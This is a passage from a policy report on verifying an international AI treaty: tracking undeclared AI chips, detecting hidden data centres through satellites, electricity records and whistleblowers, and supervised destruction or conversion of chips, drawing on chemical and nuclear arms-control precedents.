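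Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory into a monitored site, the only chips left to find are those already hidden when the treaty began. The number of hidden chips should then at least stop growing, and those chips would also age and break down.

#### Chips that China makes

Huawei's AI chips are the hardest to account for because so much of their supply chain is in China, the state that would be declaring them. But part of that supply chain was foreign until recently, and the foreign part left records. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, some of them in violation of American rules, and Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before export controls took effect.

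Some of this showed up in the memory account. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, worth some 2.65 billion dollars, did not go to any of the four big American designers in Epoch AI's model. That share had been about a third all year, but the market had grown by about half since the previous quarter, so the amount of memory outside those four companies rose sharply. The increase fits reports that Chinese companies were buying heavily before American controls began at the end of December. One research firm estimated that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so seven million would supply 1.75 million of those chips if none failed in packaging.

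That remainder may point to hidden chips, but it does not measure how many there are. Epoch AI warns that it also includes memory for designers outside the model, stock held by suppliers, and error. The remainder also shows only that somebody bought memory, and a memory stack cannot be used for training until a factory attaches it to a die.

As China makes more of its own memory, these foreign records will become less informative. The Hudson Institute cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 counts as more than two H100s, so the low and high ends of the Huawei forecast differ by over 200,000 H100-equivalents, and only inspectors inside Chinese factories could reduce that uncertainty much.

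### Registers and location checks in law

American export rules already make some use of component accounts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, US policy on licences to sell the H200 in China requires proof that the sales will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. One can check this by calculating how much memory, packaging and wafer capacity the exported chips use. The calculation does not show where a chip goes after delivery.

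As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to report signs that a chip had been diverted, and the Commerce Department could keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. That record would be the start of a register, but a treaty would need the same entries for chips that stay in the United States.

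Scher and Thiergart describe how a location check could work. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves the hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different cities can narrow down the area. Network delays only make the chip seem further away than it is, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Singapore unless somebody has extracted its key and put it in a device there.

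The check needs no visit and reveals only a chip's general area, which could suit a government that worries about giving away coordinates. It works only on chips that have the feature, or on older ones retrofitted with an extra processor, and current hardware would probably need better protection for the key. Because a chip that is switched off cannot reply, the treaty body would have to visit whenever a chip failed to reply, and an ordinary power cut might require thousands of visits.

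## Finding chips that were never declared

Inspectors may have no reason to look for chips that never entered the accounts. Even when the accounts show that 15,000 chips are missing, inspectors still have to find the building that holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller clusters start to matter, because the other two tasks involve only chips that inspectors already know about.

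### Cooling equipment seen from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can measure that equipment in satellite pictures to estimate the site's power, and from that the number of chips. Using this method along with regulatory filings and data on chips, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the power of a Google data centre in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and its chips at about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

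A site that large is easy to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what an analyst would see at three smaller sizes:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about ten megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is odd.
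- A site with 1,000 gives off about one megawatt. It can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also sit on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The main evidence for a limit near ten megawatts comes from a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do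 better.

A perfect score above ten megawatts also doesn't show how often the program raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors in a country with a million large buildings would have a thousand innocent sites to rule out. And a test sample can include only known data centres, so it may not show how well the program would find one that a government had tried to hide.

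Heat-sensing satellites can help because data centres run day and night, so their temperature may change little. Scher and Thiergart consider both kinds of satellite search feasible within a year, but they doubt that pictures can distinguish an AI data centre from any other.

A site at the ten-megawatt limit will also be able to hold more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts would then support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 8,400 at the site's current ratio of computing power to electricity. A treaty would stop this trend if it kept new chips out of hidden sites.

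### Electricity records

A data centre draws nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could list every customer with high, steady demand and check what each one does.

A list of sites that draw more than ten megawatts would be manageable, but it would include more than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have similar demand, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 in the United States. Lowering the threshold to one megawatt raises the number of data centres to somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000, and adds hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kilowatts, a hidden cluster is one among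 millions of ordinary customers in the United States.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, suggests that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been turned into a data centre. That would be practical for smelters, but there are too many supermarkets to inspect them all. Electricity records come from utilities in the suspected country, and they would not show a site with its own generators.

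Electricity records are worth combining with satellite pictures, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusual amount of electricity. Inspectors can concentrate on sites that look suspicious in both. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are little use for searching a whole country.

### People who know

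Every data centre has builders, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal that it exists. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite pictures only as a supplement. They argue that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, but they call the effectiveness of all three unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, not clusters of a few dozen.

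The number of people makes a large difference. Suppose that each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, and that each decides independently:

- with 500 insiders, the chance of at least one report is 99 percent;
- with 100 insiders, it is 63 percent;
- with 20 insiders, it is 18 percent.

A government would choose its staff for loyalty, so the real chances could be much lower. Small sites also leave fewer traces in permits, company documents and the local press, so researchers can miss them even when nobody is hiding them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch AI, some American data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

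To make reporting safer, MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation, cancel secrecy clauses in employment contracts and oblige states to offer informants and their families asylum. Asylum is probably the most important of these, since a government that runs a secret data centre is unlikely to protect the technician who reports it. A 1992 American law set some precedent by offering up to 750 visas to weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union. The drafters hesitate over cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to defect.

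Inspectors could also track AI researchers. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If 30 of those left their jobs and stopped publishing, other governments might notice. Barnett makes a similar point but warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. A secret project run largely by AI agents would also have fewer people who could reveal it.

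Interviews can tell inspectors where to look, but the items can easily be gone before inspectors arrive, as happened in Syria. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW the exact location of 75 cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authorities to keep the cylinders there, but it could not get safe access until January 2026. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), officials then told the inspectors that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the team found parts that might have come from the cylinders.

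### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any party to demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another party's territory. No party had done so by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments had instead asked for special missions to Syria and several other countries. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection there. Governments probably hold back partly because a fruitless inspection embarrasses the accuser and naming a site can reveal how a spy agency learned about it.

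The OPCW keeps teams trained for these inspections, but many governments have not made the necessary arrangements. At the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not named an airport or other point where inspectors could enter, and 20 had given inadequate or no information about visas. The OPCW's staff also cannot start an inquiry themselves. In March 2026, discussing alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, the Director-General said that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request and had no authority to act alone.

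Under MIRI's draft treaty, the treaty's technical staff could bring their own analysis to the Executive Council, which could then propose an inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, whereas the Convention allows 108 hours after the inspection team arrives. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches matter more for chips than for artillery shells, because two people could carry a 16-chip cluster out to a van. But the United States or China could veto the inspection before the 24 hours begin.

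The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country. If satellite pictures and electricity records narrowed the search to 500 buildings, and one of them held the hidden chips, 20 random visits would have a 4 percent chance of finding it. Challenge inspections are useful for confirming good intelligence, but a treaty body could not rely on them to search a country. Even with a cooperative government, the OPCW visited only 20 of more than 100 suspected Syrian locations in the year to March 2026.

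### When a state is trying to hide

MIRI's drafters are more hopeful about detection than Koopmanschap and Barten. The two papers rate several of the same methods by cluster size, in H100-equivalents:

| Method | Koopmanschap and Barten, no concealment | Koopmanschap and Barten, active concealment | MIRI's draft, international checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Work at 10,000; fail at 1,000 | Partly work at 100,000; fail at 10,000 | Very useful at 10,000; somewhat useful at 1,000 |
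| Aircraft and drones | Work at 10,000; partly work at 1,000 | Partly work at 100,000; fail at 10,000 | Rated together with satellites |
| Electricity records | Work at 100,000; partly work at 10,000 and 1,000 | Partly work at 100,000; fail at 10,000 | Very useful at 10,000; not rated useful at 1,000 |

The ratings are fairly similar when nobody is hiding anything. Most of the disagreement comes from concealment, which MIRI's ratings do not treat separately. The draft forbids states to conceal anything from one another's satellites, a rule taken from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but a government willing to hide a data centre would break that rule too. A method rated "very useful" can also help find thousands of clusters and still miss the one that a state has tried hardest to hide.

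MIRI's drafters also have more confidence in whistleblower programmes and supply-chain tracking, which they rate as very useful for international checks down to 16 H100-equivalents. They argue that states would sign such a treaty only if alarm about AI were widespread, and that some insiders would then share the alarm and speak up. This is plausible for a commercial data centre with hundreds of staff, but less so for a small, hand-picked team on a military base, where the drafters concede that intelligence gathering may not be feasible.

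Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its chips, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that their evidence on concealment is thin, and they do not estimate what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all the methods. But no one has tested the optimistic view against a well-hidden data centre either, so a government deciding whether to give up its own chips would be wise to base its plans on the pessimistic view.

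### Cheaper training

As training methods improve, a hidden cluster becomes more useful even if nobody adds a chip to it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress by taking the capability of an older model and looking for later models that match it with less training. Barnett puts the yearly saving at between threefold and sixtyfold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds slower progress than an earlier study, which had put the total gain over ten years at a factor of 22,000, or about 2.7 a year. The newer paper can account for a factor of about 3,360, or 2.25 a year. It also finds that the gains depend on scale, and that for tiny training runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might have saved only a factor of 20. This suggests that small clusters benefit less than large ones, but 10^16 is a hundred million times below MIRI's limit of 10^24,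 so treaty designers could not rely on this effect to help much.

To see the effect on a treaty, suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP on the day the treaty starts, and that a state can run its hidden chips for a year before anyone finds them. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations in a year, so the state needs about 3,200. If research continues, that number falls:

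| Years after the treaty starts | Cost falls 2.25-fold a year | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,420 | 1,070 | 53 |
| 2 | 630 | 360 | 1 |
| 3 | 280 | 120 | 1 |
| 4 | 125 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 56 | 13 | 1 |

Even the initial 3,200 chips are too few for satellites to find reliably. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, the cluster fits into a 12-metre container by the fourth year. By the fifth, it is below the 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft requires a declaration, so its owner could legally keep it without telling anyone. At the sixtyfold rate, this would take about 15 months, though that rate is the top of the range and may not last.

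Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous capability. If it is 10^27 FLOP, every starting number in the table is ten times larger. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, developers go from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in about 17 months.

Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain it measured at 2023 scales to one change, the switch from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Costs could therefore stay flat for years under a research ban and then drop suddenly after one discovery. MIRI's draft includes such a ban, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need one to restrain AI for more than a few months.

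### How many hidden chips a treaty can tolerate

The same arithmetic gives the size of the hidden cluster that a treaty could survive:

largest tolerable cluster = FLOP needed for the dangerous capability ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds until discovery)

If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a hidden site takes a year to find, a treaty could tolerate about 3,200 undeclared H100s. If inspectors reliably found hidden sites within three months, it could tolerate about 12,800, and satellites can often see clusters larger than that. If discovery took five years, as it easily could for a small site, the number would fall to 640 even without any progress in training methods.

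Public sources may leave about a million H100-equivalents untraced, roughly 300 times the one-year figure, though most of them probably belong to ordinary companies in small lots. The danger comes from chips that one owner can use together, so 3,200 chips scattered among 400 firms are much less worrying than 3,200 in one bunker. Methods for training across distant sites are reducing this difference.

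Governments could also deliberately increase the number of hidden chips. Barnett warns that a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips, and that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres. That refusal would cause suspicion even if the data centres held nothing prohibited.

As training gets cheaper, a treaty body could lower the size at which owners must declare a cluster, or limit the memory of clusters that stay unregistered. But inspectors would then have to look for clusters small enough to resemble any other air-conditioned room. Barnett expects controls on computing power to eventually become unworkable if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

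## Moving, switching off and destroying chips

Most owners who declare their chips could keep using them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would allow chips to keep running in monitored buildings. Owners would have to switch chips off where inspectors cannot check their use, and destroy them under supervision once they break or go out of service. The drafters also considered having working chips destroyed but decided against it, which leaves other states less time to react if a party breaks the treaty.

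### From an office to a monitored site

Take again the company with 40 H100s in an office. How soon they come under control depends on the size of the cluster. An appendix to MIRI's draft gives this timetable, with the last column based on the drafters' assumptions about speed:

| Deadline | Clusters covered (H100-equivalents) | What happens | Time the smallest of them needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
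| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | Monitoring starts on site; staff stop anyone removing chips | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | Authorities trace them through sales records and interviews | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | Clusters below 1,000 move to secure sites under escort | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | Authorities find and register the rest | 2 years |

The first and last columns nearly match because a cluster just above each limit gets about as long as it would need for one training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the treaty allows. Larger clusters in the same band get too much time. For example, an owner with 9,000 H100s could finish such a run in 31 hours, but the deadline is day 10. Authorities would do better to start with the largest clusters in each band and work down.

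States could meet the first deadline only if they prepared before the treaty took effect. The draft expects them to have located their clusters above 1,000, fitted out buildings to receive chips and trained staff by then. A few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, so most chips would be monitored within days, but reaching most clusters would take much longer.

This timetable allows up to two years for the office cluster, but Article V of the same draft allows only 120 days. One could reconcile the two by reading day 100 as the deadline for owners to report everything, and the rest of the two years as time to find those who did not. But under the current wording, a state that discovered the 40 chips in month ten would already have breached Article V.

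When the chips move, workers would record the serial numbers, pack the servers into sealed crates and travel with inspectors to the new site, where both sides would count the chips again. The technical body can demand records of everyone who had custody on the way. The new site should be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, so that foreign inspectors can get there quickly. The company would still own its chips. Many data centres have little spare power or cooling, so the drafters expect that states may have to build more before they can finish moving the chips.

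### Keeping a cluster switched off

After an owner powers down a cluster, inspectors or instruments must keep checking that it stays off. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a meter on the power supply would immediately show if a large cluster restarted.

A power meter might not reveal that a small part of the cluster is running. Suppose an idle hall still uses 300 kilowatts for pumps, lights and security. A chip with its share of the cooling needs about one kilowatt, so the owner could cut the pumps' use by 100 kilowatts and run 100 chips without changing the total. Those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. Inspectors would want to unplug the racks, seal the connectors and point cameras at the seals. They could also store the network switches elsewhere, which would add days to any restart. Workers close a chemical weapons plant in a similar way, by disconnecting its controls and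 blocking its pipes.

Continuous monitoring on this scale has precedents. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present.

The treaty would need fewer inspectors if its Executive Council could disable chips remotely. MIRI's drafters think a secure way to do this is two to five years away, though engineers might need only one or two years to retrofit chips that states already track. Until then, other governments can use seals and cameras to detect that someone has restarted a cluster, but not to prevent it.

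### Ruining a chip for good

An H100 module consists of a processor slightly under three centimetres across, five stacks of high-bandwidth memory about a centimetre wide, and a circuit board that supplies power and connections. Destroying the module must above all ruin the processor. The memory matters too, because only three companies make it, and that scarcity might make it worth trying to salvage a stack even though removing one intact is difficult. Boards are easier to replace. Workshops in China already take processors off gaming cards and solder them onto new boards for AI work. Repairers can still use old boards for spare parts, however. The draft's ban on unauthorised salvage covers all these components.

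Official guidance on destroying hardware would help only partly, because it was written to protect data. The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires staff to break up solid-state devices in an approved machine or burn them above 500°C. For ordinary dynamic memory, which loses its contents without electricity, cutting the power for an hour is enough. This includes the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, so a chip unplugged for an hour could meet the rule for its main memory and still compute as well as before. Burning might not disable processors either, because silicon melts at about 1,400°C. A treaty body would have to test whether they still work after a fire at 500°C.

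*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes several ways to destroy a storage device. Shredding cuts the device into small particles, pulverising grinds it to powder, and disintegration breaks it down until little or nothing is recognisable. The guidelines warn that bending a device or shooting a hole through it may leave data that a laboratory can recover. They also advise against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much information in a small area.

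That worry mostly disappears if the aim is to stop a chip computing, because a fragment of a processor is useless without the rest, even though a fragment of memory may still hold readable data. An older manual, the NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), specified particles of about two millimetres. Shredding to that size would break an 814-square-millimetre H100 processor into about 200 pieces. A scrapyard shredder that cuts boards into strips several centimetres wide would be too coarse, because a memory stack or even a whole processor could come through undamaged. The treaty should require particles much smaller than the smallest part worth salvaging.

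#### Matching, sampling and certificates

The draft leaves the destruction procedure to an annex that nobody has written. It might work like this:

1. Inspectors compare each module's serial number with the register and, if the chip still works, read the identity stored inside it.
2. They choose some modules at random and X-ray or open them to confirm that the right processor is inside.
3. Staff take out any storage drives for separate wiping.
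4. Inspectors weigh the batch, watch it go through the machine and weigh the debris.
5. They search the debris for pieces that are too large.
6. Both sides sign a certificate, and the technical body removes the chips from the register.

The NSA has staff strip off labels before destruction and mix the debris afterwards, which would make a chip impossible to trace unless someone had already recorded it. The sample certificate in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* includes the maker, model, serial number and method of destruction. A treaty certificate would also need the inspectors' names and the result of the sampling.

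The second step guards against a state keeping a working chip and handing over a dead one of the same model with a forged label. A dead chip cannot respond to an electronic challenge, so inspectors would have to look for physical marks that they recorded while the original was working.

Inspectors need not open many modules. Suppose a state wants to divert 390 H100s, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, by replacing 8 chips with substitutes in each batch of 400. It would have to do this in 49 batches. If inspectors open 10 modules per batch and can recognise a substitute, they have an 18 percent chance of finding one in any given batch. The state's chance of escaping detection across all 49 is less than 1 in 20,000.

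### How INF and START eliminated missiles

The 1987 INF treaty is the closest precedent for destroying working equipment while a rival watches. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and their launchers, support structures and support equipment, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives totals of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems.

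The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the items to be eliminated for each type of missile. A chip treaty would need a similar list, since an H100 module and a rack of Google's TPUs have different parts. MIRI's ban on salvage is stricter than the protocol, which let the owner remove the nuclear device and guidance system from each missile before eliminating it. Both countries therefore kept some of the most valuable components.

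START I had separate procedures for mobile missiles and silos, according to texts published by the Federation of American Scientists. Mobile missiles went to designated facilities, where the owner removed the warheads and other parts before inspectors confirmed what each item was. Silos cannot be moved, so the owner blew up or dug out the top of each one on site. This could take up to 180 days, and the owner then had to leave the hole open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could see it. Satellites could not confirm that a chip had been shredded, so other governments would depend on reports from inspectors on site.

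Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, a missile counted towards the limits until the procedure for eliminating it was complete. MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until it has a certificate is similar. According to *START I*, a legal analysis of the treaty, the negotiators had agreed no procedure for a heavy bomber without a tail section, so such a bomber could not be eliminated until a joint commission approved one. Similarly, an unusual new AI chip would stay on the register until the technical body approved a way to destroy it, which would give its owner a reason to cooperate.

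The INF Treaty required the two sides to destroy about two and a half missiles a day over three years, while a treaty that eliminated ten million chips in the same time would have to destroy about 9,100 a day. Machines could handle that easily. Chips are small and harmless to touch, so the work would be far simpler than draining nerve agent from old rockets, and most of the labour would go into checking serial numbers.

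By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles banned under the INF Treaty, but the United States left the treaty in August 2019, citing a new Russian missile of the banned type, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. Russia had kept the engineers and factories it needed to build one.

### Paying the owners

The United States spent some $40 billion safely destroying its chemical weapons, which had no resale value. Destroying AI chips would cost little beyond the value of the chips themselves, but that value is large. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, ten million would cost roughly $310 billion. Older chips are worth less, and prices would fall as soon as a treaty banned the largest training runs, so governments and owners would probably argue over which date to use for the valuation.

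MIRI's drafters suggest that governments could buy chips and put them in monitored sites. Owners who prefer to keep their chips might get subsidised electricity at those sites. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for secret use. This would work only if governments paid more than repair shops do.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The drafters mention it as one possible legal route to centralising chips. A company that keeps its chips in a monitored data centre still owns them, although it might claim that the new restrictions destroyed most of their value.

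An order to destroy working chips would raise a harder legal question, because two Supreme Court decisions support different answers. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court ruled that a federal programme claiming part of farmers' raisin crop was a taking, which confirmed that the Takings Clause protects movable goods as well as land. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia cut down cedars that carried an apple-tree disease without paying for the cedars' value. The government could compare AI chips to the diseased cedars. Owners would reply that ordinary computers are harmless when monitored, and would cite the treaty's own rules as evidence. Congress might well choose to compensate owners rather than face years of lawsuits.

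### Whether to destroy working chips

The argument for destroying chips is that it lengthens breakout time. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre of that size, other countries would have less than two weeks to agree on a response and carry it out. MIRI estimates that if states dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed.

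Destroying only the chips would gain much less time. At the yields in the earlier factory example, 100,000 H100s take about 2,500 wafers, which a working factory could probably deliver within a year. The estimate of a decade may also be too high for a country with its own advanced chip industry. AI chips used only about a tenth of the most advanced wafers in 2025, and no government would close the factories that also make phone processors. States could more plausibly shut the lines for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which serve mainly AI. A country with advanced wafer factories would then have to rebuild only those lines, while a country with no chip industry would need far longer.

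The drafters favor keeping the chips because people could go on using existing AI models, the right to own supervised chips would encourage states to join, and a treaty that spares working hardware would win political support more easily. Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time, but the drafters believe that inspectors can track chips and check their use, so they do not think the extra time is clearly worth losing these benefits. They admit that they may have misjudged this tradeoff.

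Monitoring by inspectors does not fully answer the argument about breakout, because it reveals a violation without slowing it down. The draft relies on other states to act within days by disabling the clusters or, as a last resort, bombing them. That threat might be credible against a small country, but attacking data centres in the United States or China could start a major war, and governments might still be debating whether to attack when the training run finished.

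Extra time also does not guarantee that other governments will stop a violation. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, and other governments did not stop it from testing its first bomb almost four years later, in October 2006.

Hidden chips are another reason to be cautious about destroying declared ones. By the earlier calculation, about 3,200 undeclared H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. If every other state had destroyed its chips, the state that hid these would have the most powerful cluster in the world. Its rivals would have to manufacture new hardware to catch up, whereas they could restart sealed chips within days. Destruction is therefore safest when inspectors are good at finding secret sites. Inspectors would not yet have that ability in a treaty's first years, so powering down the largest training clusters looks like the better choice during that period.

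### Letting the stock wear out

Governments could also reduce the stock slowly by limiting new production. According to MIRI's draft, AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years. The draft's Executive Council could cap global production of these chips.

At first the effect would be small, because most chips are new. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and purchases doubled each year until production stopped. In the final year, owners would have bought 16 chips for every one they bought four years earlier. The stock would then fall to 97 percent of its original size after one year, 90 percent after two, 77 percent after three, 52 percent after four and zero after five.

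The real decline would probably be slower. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity, and they would have little reason to do so if no new chips were on sale. Chips that are switched off also wear much less. Supervised destruction would still matter, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a chip had worn out or been moved to a secret site.

If production continues under a cap, the stock eventually settles at a simple level:

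long-run stock = chips made per year × years each chip lasts

If there are ten million chips and each lasts five years, capping production at two million a year keeps the total constant, and capping it at one million eventually halves it. The factories would survive under either cap, so a state that took control of one could rebuild the stock faster than if the industry no longer existed.

As written, the cap would allow old chips to be replaced and the stock to expand modestly for approved uses, so it would shrink the stock only if the Council set it lower. The drafters mention a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if inspectors could not monitor production or stop smuggling. Even the ordinary cap needs the consent of both the United States and China.

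## Converting facilities and materials to permitted use

A government that does not want to destroy its chips could alter them, or the buildings that house them, so that they serve only permitted purposes. States have already done this with chemical weapons plants and with uranium from nuclear warheads. Because the owner might later try to undo a conversion, the best way to compare conversions is by how much undoing them would cost, how long it would take, and whether other governments would notice in time.

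### Weapons plants that became factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires states to demolish their chemical weapons plants. But Article V lets a state ask to keep one for peaceful work in "exceptional cases of compelling need". The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful factory that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals.

The treaty's verification annex, available as FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets out the procedure:

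1. The state applies within 30 days of deciding to convert the plant, and no later than four years after joining. It must justify the request, list what it will keep and destroy, and explain how it will avoid leaving weapons capacity on standby.
2. Inspectors visit within 90 days, and the OPCW's Director-General recommends conditions.
3. The Conference decides, on the Executive Council's recommendation. If any party objects, governments consult for up to 90 days.
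4. The state and the OPCW agree on the permitted uses and the inspections. Work may not start before that.
5. The state destroys all the specialised equipment and removes any features of the buildings that an ordinary factory would not have.

The plant may never again handle chemicals from Schedule 1, or from Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but can also go into weapons. For ten years, inspectors may enter any part of it at any time and take samples. In 2012 the Executive Council added another five years of inspections, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). If a state demolishes its plant instead, inspections end as soon as the Director-General certifies the demolition.

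By August 2025, 14 states had declared 97 chemical weapons production plants. Thirteen states had destroyed 74 of them and five had converted the other 23, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. NACWC reports that seven of the converted plants are still monitored. Syria added another plant to its declaration in June 2026.

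By the end of 2018, OPCW inspectors had spent 9,352 working days at production plants, less than 4 percent of their total time on chemical weapons. They spent most of the rest at the plants that destroyed the weapons, where inspectors had to be present throughout.

#### Rabta

Libya's Rabta complex shows how hard it can be to decide which equipment counts as specialised. One building held a pharmaceutical plant and, behind a wall, a production line for sulfur mustard that ran in 1989 and 1990. When sanctions made the main ingredient hard to import, workers produced it in the pharmaceutical plant and piped it to the mustard line.

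After joining the Convention in 2004, Libya asked to use Rabta to make cheap medicines for AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. The deadline for conversions had passed the year before, so the parties changed the annex. The OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) records that the Conference approved the conversion and gave Libya three years from the date the change took effect to finish it.

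Some of the American and British experts who visited Rabta thought that Libya had used several of the pharmaceutical reactors to make the mustard ingredient. The rules would have required Libya to destroy every reactor used this way, but Libya admitted to using only one, and the US government accepted that. Equipment used to make chemical weapons may therefore have stayed in the medicine factory. The OPCW (2025) reports that inspectors visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024, presumably the two Rabta factories. That was 20 years after the conversion was approved, so inspections can continue long after approval.

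### Warhead uranium that became reactor fuel

In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons and sell the result to the United States as fuel for power stations. That was enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads. The first shipment arrived in 1995 and the last in December 2013. For much of that time, the fuel produced about a tenth of American electricity.

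Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235. Russian plants turned it into a gas and mixed it with uranium at 1.5 percent to make fuel at about 4.4 percent. Two balances determine the quantities, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

product = feed + blendstock

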